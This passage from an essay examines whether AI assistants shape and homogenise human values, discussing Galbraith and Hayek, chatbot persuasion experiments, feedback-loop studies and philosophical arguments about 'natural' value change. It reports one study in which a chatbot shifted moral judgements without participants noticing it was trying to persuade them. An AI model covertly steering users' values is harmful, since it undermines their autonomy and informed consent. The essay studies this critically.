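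Norms also change for many reasons at once, so some campaigns will precede a change they did not cause. If 500 companies each tried to establish a custom, and 2% of those customs would have spread anyway, ten companies would appear to have succeeded even if none of them had any effect, and those ten would have good reason to publicize their success. Much of the evidence for the best-known cases comes from people who benefited from being thought effective. Ayer reported to its client on its own results, and Bernays sold his services as a persuader. Their records are much better evidence of what they tried to do than of what they achieved.

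### Galbraith's dependence effect

The size of these effects doesn't determine whether a want loses its value if a producer created it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that such wants do lose their value. Economists usually justify producing more goods by pointing out that people want them. Galbraith replied that this works only if the wants exist independently of production, and that in a rich society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when people see what their neighbours own, and actively, through advertising. He called this the dependence effect.

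Galbraith compared someone who defends production that creates the wants it satisfies to an onlooker who praises a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel the squirrel is turning. He also compared them to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is filling them by running people over. Galbraith took the need for advertising as a sign that a want was not urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that goods people would not want without advertising have no urgency or usefulness.

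Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted that people would not want most goods if others did not produce them. He thought people learn nearly all their wants, apart from food, shelter and sex, from those around them. But he argued that this doesn't make the wants unimportant. By Galbraith's reasoning, all art would be nearly worthless, since nobody wanted novels before writers produced them. Hayek did not think his own taste for Jane Austen was original to him. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature, and he did not think this made the enjoyment less valuable.

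Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to shape consumers' wants, but so do its competitors, and their "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only one part of the environment that shapes a person's tastes. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers want.

### Applying the exchange to AI

The two economists disagreed about consumer goods, but the same problem arises when an AI system serves values it helped form, as with Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories. Galbraith was right that a process can't be justified only by its success in satisfying wants it created, but wrong to infer that such wants are worthless. If an assistant helps someone develop a taste for poetry, the poetry is no less worth reading. But the developer needs a reason other than the user's satisfaction to think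 it is worth reading.

Hayek was right that a want's origin doesn't discredit it, as the regress argument also implies. The rest of his reply depends on producers' efforts being uncoordinated, which is truer of some producers than others. It describes most of the 288 brands well, since few could noticeably increase even their own sales. De Beers is a poor fit because the cartel controlled the supply of diamonds and could promote the whole custom without helping a rival. Car makers competed with each other, but they worked together to change what people thought streets were for.

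Hayek thought that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, other people's example would soon offset any harm. That is plausible if those people have listened to different producers, but if they have all heard the same message, their example reinforces it. Suppose a campaign directly persuades 5% of couples to buy a diamond ring, and every ten couples who buy one lead eight more to do the same. The total is then 5 + 4 + 3.2 + …, or 25%. Lefferts relied on the same effect when he let bystanders' laughter enforce the rules for pedestrians.

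Neither economist paid much attention to whether people could tell who was trying to influence them. Someone who saw a De Beers advertisement knew that a company wanted to sell diamonds. A newspaper reader who read that pedestrians caused most accidents may not have known that car manufacturers had produced the statistics. Companies with equal stakes could create equally strong wants in either way, but only the person who saw the advertisement would know there was a reason to be sceptical.

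## Whether AI reduces the number of independent influences

Car makers helped change what Americans thought streets were for, partly because many newspapers relied on the same statistics. A few AI models could play a similar role on a much larger scale. Teng and colleagues cite estimates that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and over 150 million use Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Even if people's values have always had outside sources, AI might differ from earlier influences by making those sources less independent of each other. This would happen only if the leading models pushed people in similar directions and the effects lasted.

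Much also depends on whether people encounter a model only directly or also through their other sources. Suppose a person has ten equal sources of influence and then gives a chatbot a fifth of her attention. Her effective number of sources falls only from 10 to 9.6. But if the original ten take half of their material from the same model, the model's total share is 60%, and her effective number of sources falls to 2.7.

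### Whether the models agree with one another

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, but the models also produced 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Many of these came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river.

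The models do favour one idea, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The larger problem is that nobody collected human answers for comparison, and people might well choose rivers too. Jiang and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to different prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs counted as highly similar. The original same-prompt pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so users who want variety can get more of it.

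Agreement on questions with right answers is also hard to interpret. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their successes are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 68% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each gets 60% of the rest right, again independently. The figure rises to 76% only because the questions differ in difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found much less excess agreement among 72 models after allowing for difficulty. For some pairs, excess agreement became slightly negative.

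This correction can also hide real dependence. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions they all miss will look difficult. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they examined OpenAI's models alone, but they did find it when they added other companies' models to the analysis. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. A claim that models are too similar therefore depends on the choice of baseline, as does a claim that values are uninfluenced.

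### Moving together without becoming alike

Models with different outputs could still move their users in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones, such as whether to take a better-paid job that meant leaving a city one's partner likes. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled 19 descriptions of people with different values.

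Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI systems. The chatbots' instructions named no values and told them not to recommend anything. Rahman and colleagues then subtracted participants' average rating for social values, such as tradition and concern for others, from their average rating for personal values, such as independence and achievement.

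Compared with the readers, ChatGPT users moved 0.43 points towards personal values, Claude users 0.38 and Gemini users 0.31. These shifts are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as those in earlier experiments that deliberately targeted particular values. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 points and could have been due to chance.

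Participants moved in the same direction on average without becoming more alike in which values they favoured. A shift that everyone shares does not change the differences between them. The participants' advice did not converge either, though it contained words and ideas from their own conversations. By the third dilemma, however, chatbot users differed less in how strongly they prioritised some values over others. A researcher who measured only the diversity of people's values or writing would have missed the common shift.

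Competition between three companies evidently did not make their chatbots push users in different directions. But the experiment doesn't show that the models' values caused the shift. Chatbot users spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than readers did, and talking it through with a friend might have had the same effect. A comparison group that talked to people instead of chatbots would test this. All the dilemmas also involved the same kind of conflict, so the result may not apply to other values.

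The shift was brief, which is reassuring about people's lasting values but less so about their decisions, because someone who consults a chatbot before every difficult choice will be under its influence each time they make one.

A chatbot's instructions can also determine the direction in which it shifts people's views. Teng and colleagues asked 53 people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Both shifts remained two weeks later.

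Only 26 participants had any ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness, and extreme ratings often move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation for the shift. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably did not notice that it was trying to persuade them. Unlike the chatbots in the American experiment, this one moved people towards the middle from both sides, so widespread use would make a population's moral judgements more alike.

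### AI's favourite words in ordinary speech

Researchers have few good records of people's basic values from before chatbots, but they have many recordings of how people spoke. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis implying that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. But it's hard to tell from written text whether people's own vocabulary has changed, because a model may have written the words.

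Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, analysed 22 million words of mostly unscripted conversation from 17 podcasts, many of them about science and technology. Twenty words that models overuse became about 23% more common on average between 2019–2021 and 2023–2025, while the frequency of 87 synonyms hardly changed. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" became less common, and the rise in "delve" could have been due to chance. "Align" may have become more common because people were discussing AI alignment.

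Many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT's release, so the models may have picked up existing trends and accelerated them. Anderson and colleagues accept that similar changes might have occurred without AI, and that they cannot observe what would have happened. Burtch (2026) describes a similar case in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*. Programmers often choose a number, called a random seed, so that others can reproduce a program's random choices. Many already used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and entries to programming contests increasingly used it between 2019 and 2026. Burtch thinks language models reinforced the convention.

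AI can influence a culture even if it only speeds up existing changes. Many changes are under way in a culture at any time, and some would otherwise fade. A model that accelerates some changes and not others can affect which ones last.

People can also resist AI's influence. "Delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in PubMed abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025, perhaps because writers had come to associate it with AI. A shift in values would be harder to notice and avoid than the use of a conspicuous word. Burtch also argues that convergence in language need not mean convergence in ideas, and someone can start saying "surpass" without changing any moral view. The podcast study is reasonable evidence that people pick up habits from AI systems, but weak evidence that they pick up values.

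### Signs of a feedback loop

Qiu and colleagues proposed that an AI adviser and its users can lock in each other's beliefs. To test this, they simulated 100 people with different views on a political or social question, using a small OpenAI model to play each person. Another copy of the model summarised the group's views and reported back to them as an expert. On all four questions, the group ended up close to one extreme. Since language models played the people, this may partly reflect how such models respond when told to trust an authority.

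They also examined real use, in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related clusters, and picked out those most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity was

D = 1 − log R / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. R is T divided by the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts, averaged over many pairs. If the tree has 10,000 concepts and every pair shares a cluster of 100, R is 100 and D is 0.5. D ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones.

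The diversity of value-related concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Qiu and colleagues expected to see this if each version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was also negative after allowing for many other differences, but could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

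Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might have been better at certain tasks and so attracted more requests for them. People's requests to a chatbot are also indirect evidence of their values, since a student who requests an essay on religion may have no religious views. The data are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish that one exists.

### How a faithful assistant can slow change

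Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant whose only fault is that it serves the person its user used to be. In their simulations, a user's values V change for four reasons at each step:

change in V = random exploration + s(average of neighbours' V − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

As in the single-user version, the assistant pulls the user towards its record M at rate α, and the user learns at rate w which values E suit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", and it represents both how closely the assistant's behaviour follows its record of the user and how much that behaviour influences the user. The full model adds small random experiments and a pull towards neighbours' values at rate s.

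Suppose a woman's town becomes more religiously mixed, and she starts to find her old suspicion of other faiths unhelpful. Her assistant has learned from years of conversations and keeps suggesting news and activities that suit her earlier views. Each suggestion pulls her back slightly, so she changes more slowly than she would have without it. She may not notice, because people in the model stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches them, and hers still matches her because her views and its suggestions have both lagged behind the change in her town.

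An assistant that updates its record faster adds less to the user's lag behind changing conditions. With the default settings, the assistant doubles that lag. If its update rate λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the lag is only a fifth longer than without an assistant.

The delay can also spread to institutions. Suppose laws and customs move towards the population's average values at rate κ, while outside forces such as new technology push them forwards at speed u. They then change at a steady speed of

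u / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ and w are both 0.05, society changes at half of u without assistants and a third of u with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because users who change slowly hold back institutions, which then give users less to adapt to.

The drift in conditions is an assumption of the model. Tomašev and colleagues chose how fast E would move and assumed that moving towards it was good for people. They acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, for instance when governments erode human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. Their model can't distinguish this case from one where moving towards E is good for people. No one has measured α in a real population.

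The basic model also differs from what Rahman and colleagues observed. Its assistants pull each user towards that user's own past, which would help to keep people different, but the chatbots in the experiment moved people in a common direction. An extension of the model, in which developers choose values that every assistant promotes, fits the experiment better. Local differences then shrink even if people from different communities have little contact.

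### Rival models and personal assistants

Personalisation could preserve differences between people. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who each have a preferred style r but also conform to a language model's style q. If c is the strength of conformity, a writer ends up with the style

(1 − c)r + cq

Suppose one writer would naturally use an expression in 10% of paragraphs and a second writer would use it in 30%, while the model uses it in 50%. If c is 0.4, the writers end up at 26% and 38%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12. Suppose the developer then keeps retraining the model equally on both writers' work. The model moves to 20%, the average of the writers' natural rates, and the writers end up at 14% and 26%. The gap is still 12 points, even though the model's original 50% rate no longer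 affects either writer.

This account of feedback is more hopeful than the lock-in model because retraining lets the writers determine the average again. It assumes that the writers have preferences the model never changes, just as defenders of a stable core assume about values. In the version with personal models, each model also learns from its own user, so the writers can remain more distinct. Thejaswi and colleagues studied style, not ideas, but the same equations could describe any trait that people average in this way.

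Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but small ones appear harder to lock in under their own equations. Lock-in requires the product of the two trust weights to exceed 1 with one person and one adviser, compared with 0.01 with 100 people. In the one-person case, at least one of the two must therefore trust the other's view more than its own. Even if lock-in occurred, different people could lock in to different answers, which would be bad for them individually but would not make the population uniform.

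Personalisation may also make a model more persuasive. In *GenAI as an "Invisible Hand" in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Access to a person's profile increased a model's influence when the model took a side. Neutral models had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, probably because they interrupted the members' agreement with each other. Language models again played the people, and Grisold and Schneider present these results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

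The finding about like-minded groups supports the best counterargument, which is that AI can add independent influences. Ruth's school, parents and elders all taught her the same things, so her effective number of sources was close to 1. If she gave a quarter of her attention to an independent assistant, that number would rise to 1.6. AI could therefore reduce the number of independent influences for people who have many and increase it for people who have few. If everyone used the same few models, Ruth might move closer to the rest of the world while the world as a whole became more uniform.

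### What would settle the question

A convincing test would randomly assign whole communities to different assistants, because people also influence their neighbours. Some communities would get a single company's assistant, some a choice of several, and some a personalised one. Researchers would measure basic values before the assignment and every year afterwards, waiting at least a week after each person's last conversation with an assistant so that temporary shifts could fade. They would need to compare average values and the differences between people, and to record how much local teachers, journalists and officials relied on the same models.

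The study would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them, if researchers assign individuals to the groups. If they assign whole towns and question 100 people in each, even a correlation of 0.01 between the values of people in the same town doubles the number needed to about 12,500 people, or 125 towns, per group.

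The study would also have to be long. Teng and colleagues call for studies over months or years, and Anderson and colleagues want to track speakers' exposure to AI along with their language. Adults' basic values usually change slowly, so five years seems a sensible minimum for studying adults. Children are more likely to acquire lasting values from an assistant, so researchers should follow some from about age ten into adulthood.

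The questionnaires should stay the same throughout, and people should score any written answers. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to decide which concepts were related to values. This is practical for millions of concepts but risky over many years, because if the measuring model changed along with the assistants, researchers could mistake a change in the model for a change in people. Guilbeault and colleagues describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture, since the same technology measures a culture and acts on it.

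The case that AI concentrates influence would be strong if rival companies' assistants moved communities in the same direction for years, and moved them further where other local sources used the same models. It would be weak if the communities moved in different directions or soon returned to their earlier values. To detect an effect that all assistants share, the study would also need communities that use no AI, which may no longer exist.

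## Whether a natural course of change would have authority

Even if researchers found enough communities without AI to learn exactly how a society's values would have changed on their own, they still wouldn't know why the society should prefer that course. Preferring it because it is natural would be an appeal to nature.

### Mill on following nature

In *Nature*, Mill looked for a sense of the word in which "follow nature" would be useful advice. In the first sense he considered, nature is everything that happens, together with its causes. A ship is as natural as a fallen tree in this sense, since both float by the same laws. Nobody can break those laws, so telling people to obey them is pointless. A man crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet obeys the laws of nature whether he keeps his balance or falls into the river.

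In the second sense, nature is whatever happens without deliberate human action. Mill thought that following nature in this sense would be irrational, because the purpose of acting is to change what would otherwise happen, as people do when they plough a field or wear clothes. He also thought it would be immoral, since storms and diseases kill people in ways we would call murder if a person did the same. Some of his contemporaries replied that natural disasters serve good ends. Mill answered that nobody thinks we should therefore cause disasters ourselves, so we have to ask what it is good to do rather than what happens in nature.

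Culture fits neither sense well. In the first sense, all cultural change is natural, including change caused by propaganda or a chatbot. In the second, almost none is, because norms spread only when people teach, copy, reward and punish one another. A defender of natural change could instead call a change natural if nobody intended it, as with the growth of trust that may have followed the medieval Church's marriage rules. But this definition doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Contempt for a minority can grow through gossip without anyone planning it, while campaigners intended to end slavery.

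Mill also noticed a looser sense of "natural", in which a person's natural state is what they were before some special cause affected them, or what they would be without it. In this sense, one man may be naturally dull but have made himself intelligent by study, and another may be naturally cheerful but misfortune has soured him. The relative baseline uses almost exactly this sense, with an AI system as the special cause. Study improved the first man and misfortune harmed the second, so knowing what someone would have been like without an influence doesn't tell us whether to welcome the influence.

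A defender might instead choose the course that a decent, well-educated society would take. Mill agreed that the cultivated character of the best people is worth following. But he pointed out that whoever cultivated it must have been guided by "a standard already chosen", and the justification for the result then comes from that standard.

### The missing premise

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality often move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The same gap can appear in the argument for a natural baseline. Suppose 60% of a population would have accepted some practice without an AI assistant, but 70% accept it with one. Concluding that the assistant should have left the figure at 60% requires a further premise, that a society ought to have the values it would have had without AI. Measuring the 60% can't establish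 that premise.

Some philosophers hold that moral facts are natural facts, so evidence about the world could in principle support moral conclusions. But to conclude that a natural course of change has authority, even they would have to show that the morally relevant fact is the absence of an AI system rather than, say, whether people flourish.

Someone could support the premise by arguing that changes without AI usually turn out better, that people would consent to them more readily, or that they are easier to undo. These are good kinds of reason, but any of them also supports a change that an AI system caused if it applies to that change.

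### The reversal test

A preference for the existing course may also be a bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the other group, 58% preferred their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable service that the first group had. Unless the groups had different service because they wanted different things, many customers must have preferred an option because they already had it.

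Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall is asked whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. The present amount could be best, but that would be surprising, because most quantities can take many values and few of those are best.

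Suppose that half of a country's people trust strangers, and that the share would rise to 55% in ten years without an AI assistant. One version of the assistant would raise it to 60% instead, and another would keep it at 50%. Someone who thinks both results would be worse than 55% needs a reason other than that 55% would have happened anyway, since that only restates that it is the default.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to meet such a challenge. Evolution may already have found the best level of a trait, change may be costly, the risks may outweigh the likely gains, or a person may think we should benefit only people who will exist whatever we do, and not replace them with different sorts of people. The last three favour keeping values as they are now over letting them change naturally. If values move from 50% to 55% without AI, laws and schools must still adapt, the outcome is still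 uncertain, and the next generation will still differ from this one.

Their second test, the double reversal test, distinguishes keeping things as they are from leaving things alone. In an example adapted to values, a recession threatens to lower trust in strangers, and a school programme keeps trust at its old level by permanently raising it by the same amount. Years later the recession ends, and trust begins to rise above its old level. If it would be wrong to cancel the programme's effect then, the higher level of trust is better, and the programme would probably have been worthwhile even without the recession.

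These tests work less well for values than for the intelligence enhancement that Bostrom and Ord mainly had in mind. By the time the recession ends, the programme has already changed the values of the people who decide whether to cancel its effect. Bob, similarly, would refuse to give up his conspiracy theories. The test is fair only if people judge both steps by the same values. It also covers only consequences. A person who objects to a company deliberately raising or lowering trust may be objecting to the company's control, without thinking that 55% is the best level.

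### Burke and Hayek on inherited rules

The best argument for deferring to a society's own course is that inherited practices may contain knowledge that no planner has. Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over generations. He thought reformers who discarded an old institution because they couldn't see its purpose might discover the purpose only after it was gone.

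*F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (Perote-Peña, 2025) describes the mechanism Hayek proposed for this idea. Hayek distinguished inherited instincts, which suit small groups, from rules that people adopt by conscious reasoning. He placed the customs that let strangers deal with one another, such as respect for property, between the two. Groups with better customs prospered and grew, and other groups copied them or lost wars to them. The people who followed a custom often did not know why it helped, as with the Latin American cooks who prevented pellagra. Hayek wrote that man is "often served better by custom than by understanding".

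Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) support part of this view in *What Makes Us Smart*. They argue that cultural evolution spreads knowledge and mental tasks across a community, so that its members can solve problems together that they couldn't solve alone. If so, a custom that seems pointless to a developer who wants to remove it might reflect knowledge that the developer lacks.

A separate argument for caution applies when a change would be hard to reverse. Suppose a proposed change in values has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the society adopts it now and can't go back, the expected value is +2. If the society could first find out whether the change was good, and adopt it only if it was, the expected value would be +6. Waiting would then be worthwhile as long as the delay reduced the expected value by less than 4. Hanson makes a similar point in The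 Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. People hesitate to replace a whole telephone system because so much depends on it, and he thinks even more depends on a society's basic values.

Neither argument relies on customs being natural. Hayek's applies only if groups try different rules, the results affect which rules survive, and success is related to what we want from a rule. The medieval serf's belief in obedience was old and widespread, but it may have lasted because the lord punished anyone who questioned it, so its age is poor evidence that it suited the serfs. A rule that a committee designed, and that many towns tried and kept, has better support than an unplanned custom that no community ever had the chance to abandon.

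Hayek's theory also depends on people who break with tradition. Perote-Peña quotes him as saying that most steps in cultural evolution were possible because some individuals broke traditional rules and their groups then prospered. If everyone had deferred to tradition, there would have been no new rules to select. Perote-Peña warns that treating surviving traditions as legitimate could justify conservatism, much as people once used Darwinism to justify eugenics.

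Selection can also leave a society with poor rules. In *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, Whitman points out that biological evolution doesn't produce perfectly adapted organisms and that we should expect similar faults in cultures. A custom that worked among farmers who knew each other may do harm in a city. The argument from accumulated knowledge is therefore a reason to investigate a custom before changing it, and perhaps to change it gradually in one place first, but it isn't a decisive reason to keep the custom.

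### Hanson's argument that selection has broken down

The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of this account of why inherited cultures worked, but thinks that modern value change no longer meets its conditions. According to *My Culture Posts*, he published *Beware Cultural Drift* in April 2024 and *Our Big Oops* in February 2025. He also explained the argument to an interviewer, Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. It runs roughly as follows:

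1. Humans owe their success mainly to cultural evolution, and its first task is to stop cultures from getting worse.
2. One person can try a new tool, but some norms, such as those about marriage or education, bind a whole society. These can improve only if societies differ and the less successful ones shrink or copy the others.
3. Selection of this kind works if there is plenty of variety, failure has serious consequences, conditions change slowly, and cultures don't change much for unrelated reasons.
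4. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Most were poor, conservative and vulnerable to famine and war, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double.
5. Governments have since merged these cultures into a few hundred nations, whose elites now share one culture. Wealth and peace protect failing cultures, the economy doubles in under 20 years, and activists deliberately change norms for reasons unrelated to survival.
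6. Deep values are therefore drifting away from what a society needs to last. Falling birth rates are the clearest sign.

Hanson expects the population to shrink, innovation to slow and societies to become less liberal. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then replace today's dominant culture, much as Christians replaced Rome's pagan culture.

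Part of his evidence for the second step comes from business. He told The Jim Rutt Show that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones, and that attempts to fix a failing company's culture usually don't work, even though managers can fire people and have a lot of money at stake. Nobody has that much power over a whole society. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that modern people inherit more abstract goals and fewer specific rules. A child can copy the rule "never work on Sunday" accurately, but has to work out what "respect other people" means from how others behave, and may get it wrong.

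A standard model from evolutionary biology shows how the conditions in the third step combine. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on it. Let θ be the practice that best suits current conditions, z the average practice across societies, V the variance between societies, and s the strength of selection. In each generation,

change in z = sV(θ − z)

If θ moves at a steady speed v, the average practice eventually lags behind it by v/(sV). Halving both variety (V) and selection (s) makes the lag four times as large. If conditions also change 50 times as fast, as the two doubling times suggest, the lag grows to 200 times its original size.

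The model also shows two gaps in the argument. First, V measures how much societies differ, not how many there are, so two hundred very different nations could respond to selection as quickly as a hundred thousand villages, although chance would matter more with fewer societies. Second, people can notice a problem and correct it themselves. If they close a share w of the gap in each generation, the lag falls to v/(sV + w), which stays finite even without selection. Hanson replies that the youth movements behind many modern changes aren't guided by what helps a society survive. That may be true of some movements, but he needs it to be true of nearly every way a society learns.

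### Why adaptiveness should be the measure

In Hanson's argument, a culture is adaptive if it helps its members and their descendants survive and multiply. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view a lack of adaptiveness is a problem, since selection has worked just as it should if the Amish replace modern liberal societies. Hanson replied there that we would lose things we value about our culture, and that Romans who liked their own culture had reason to prevent its replacement.

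This is a sensible reply, but it treats our present values as the standard and adaptiveness only as a means of protecting them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests this reasoning may be circular, because Hanson's diagnosis of what went wrong includes the wish to protect cherished values from selection. The charge is only partly fair. Hanson told Ivan that people should choose the few things they care about most and combine them with habits that can last, which is consistent because a value can't do much good once nobody holds it. But someone still has to decide which values deserve to last, and they can't decide it by looking at which ones survive.

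Adaptiveness would be a poor guide to that decision. Bostrom and Ord note that a capacity for cruelty and plunder may well have helped our ancestors reproduce. By Hanson's account, selection between cultures was strong in 1700, yet slavery and serfdom were common then. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if culture had stopped changing in 1500, when the idea of women voting would have horrified most people. Hanson could answer that he wants selection to continue rather than culture to freeze, but the example still shows that a change can be an improvement even if it alarms people who hold the old values.

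### Whether the evidence goes beyond fertility

Birth rates have fallen in many societies, and a culture whose members have too few children will shrink unless it attracts newcomers. There is much less evidence of broader decline. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that rising mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness may be further symptoms, but each could have causes largely unrelated to weaker selection between cultures. Hanson himself says that technology and business practices, which individuals and companies can vary, are improving at record rates.

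Falling fertility is also an awkward example of drift. Hanson told Ivan that about half a dozen cultural trends reduce birth rates, and that he was puzzled why so many had the same effect. Random changes would usually have mixed effects, so the pattern suggests a common cause, such as rising wealth or longer education. Hanson's definition of drift is broad enough to include such causes. But if there is such a cause, weak selection could explain only why nothing has corrected the decline, not why it began.

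The forecast of collapse depends on further assumptions. Hanson uses Charles Jones's economic model to link population and innovation, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Jones says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading researchers on cultural evolution, think that scientific institutions and formal education make innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but his doubt that it will arrive in the next 50 to 100 years already looks much too pessimistic.

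The prediction about the Amish depends on a very long extrapolation. Hanson puts their number at 400,000 and says it has doubled every 20 years for over a century. At that rate they would number about 410 million after 200 years and 8 billion after about 286. If the doubling time rose to 40 years, because families became smaller or more children left the community, reaching 8 billion would take about 570 years.

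Hanson's forecast is therefore doubtful, but his comparison between 1700 and today still matters for whether to defer to natural change. Burke and Hayek trusted inherited rules because many communities had tested them over a long time. Values that have changed within the past 50 years, across societies that copy one another, haven't passed such a test, whether or not AI influenced them. If today's changes continued without AI for another 50 years, the resulting values would have little claim to accumulated wisdom.

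### Saying what "natural" stands for

People who call a change in values natural often have a better reason in mind, which they could state directly. They may mean that no single company or government controlled the change, in which case we should ask how many independent influences produced it. They may mean that people consented, in which case we should ask whether people could see the influence and refuse it at the time, not just whether they approve of it now. Or they may mean that a later generation could change its mind, which depends on how hard the change would be to reverse, as when descendants of Breton speakers want to return to the language.

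"Natural" can also mean "tested by long experience", provided that people were free to try alternatives and drop the ones that failed. In a comparison with and without an AI system, it is harmless shorthand for "without the system", as long as nobody treats the result as a target. Mill thought the word really praises a person only when it means that they aren't pretending, and he preferred the term "sincerity". This sense is relevant here too, because a survey of collective values is of little use if people give the answers they think they should.

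The reasons for giving natural change authority can conflict, and the word "natural" obscures this. Suppose a town votes after an open debate to have its schools encourage children to trust strangers, and reviews the programme every five years. The council planned the change, but most adults consented to it and can end it. In the same town, contempt for a minority spreads through gossip. Nobody controls it, the minority never agreed to it, and it may last for generations. In everyday speech, only the contempt spread naturally, but the school programme is much easier to defend.
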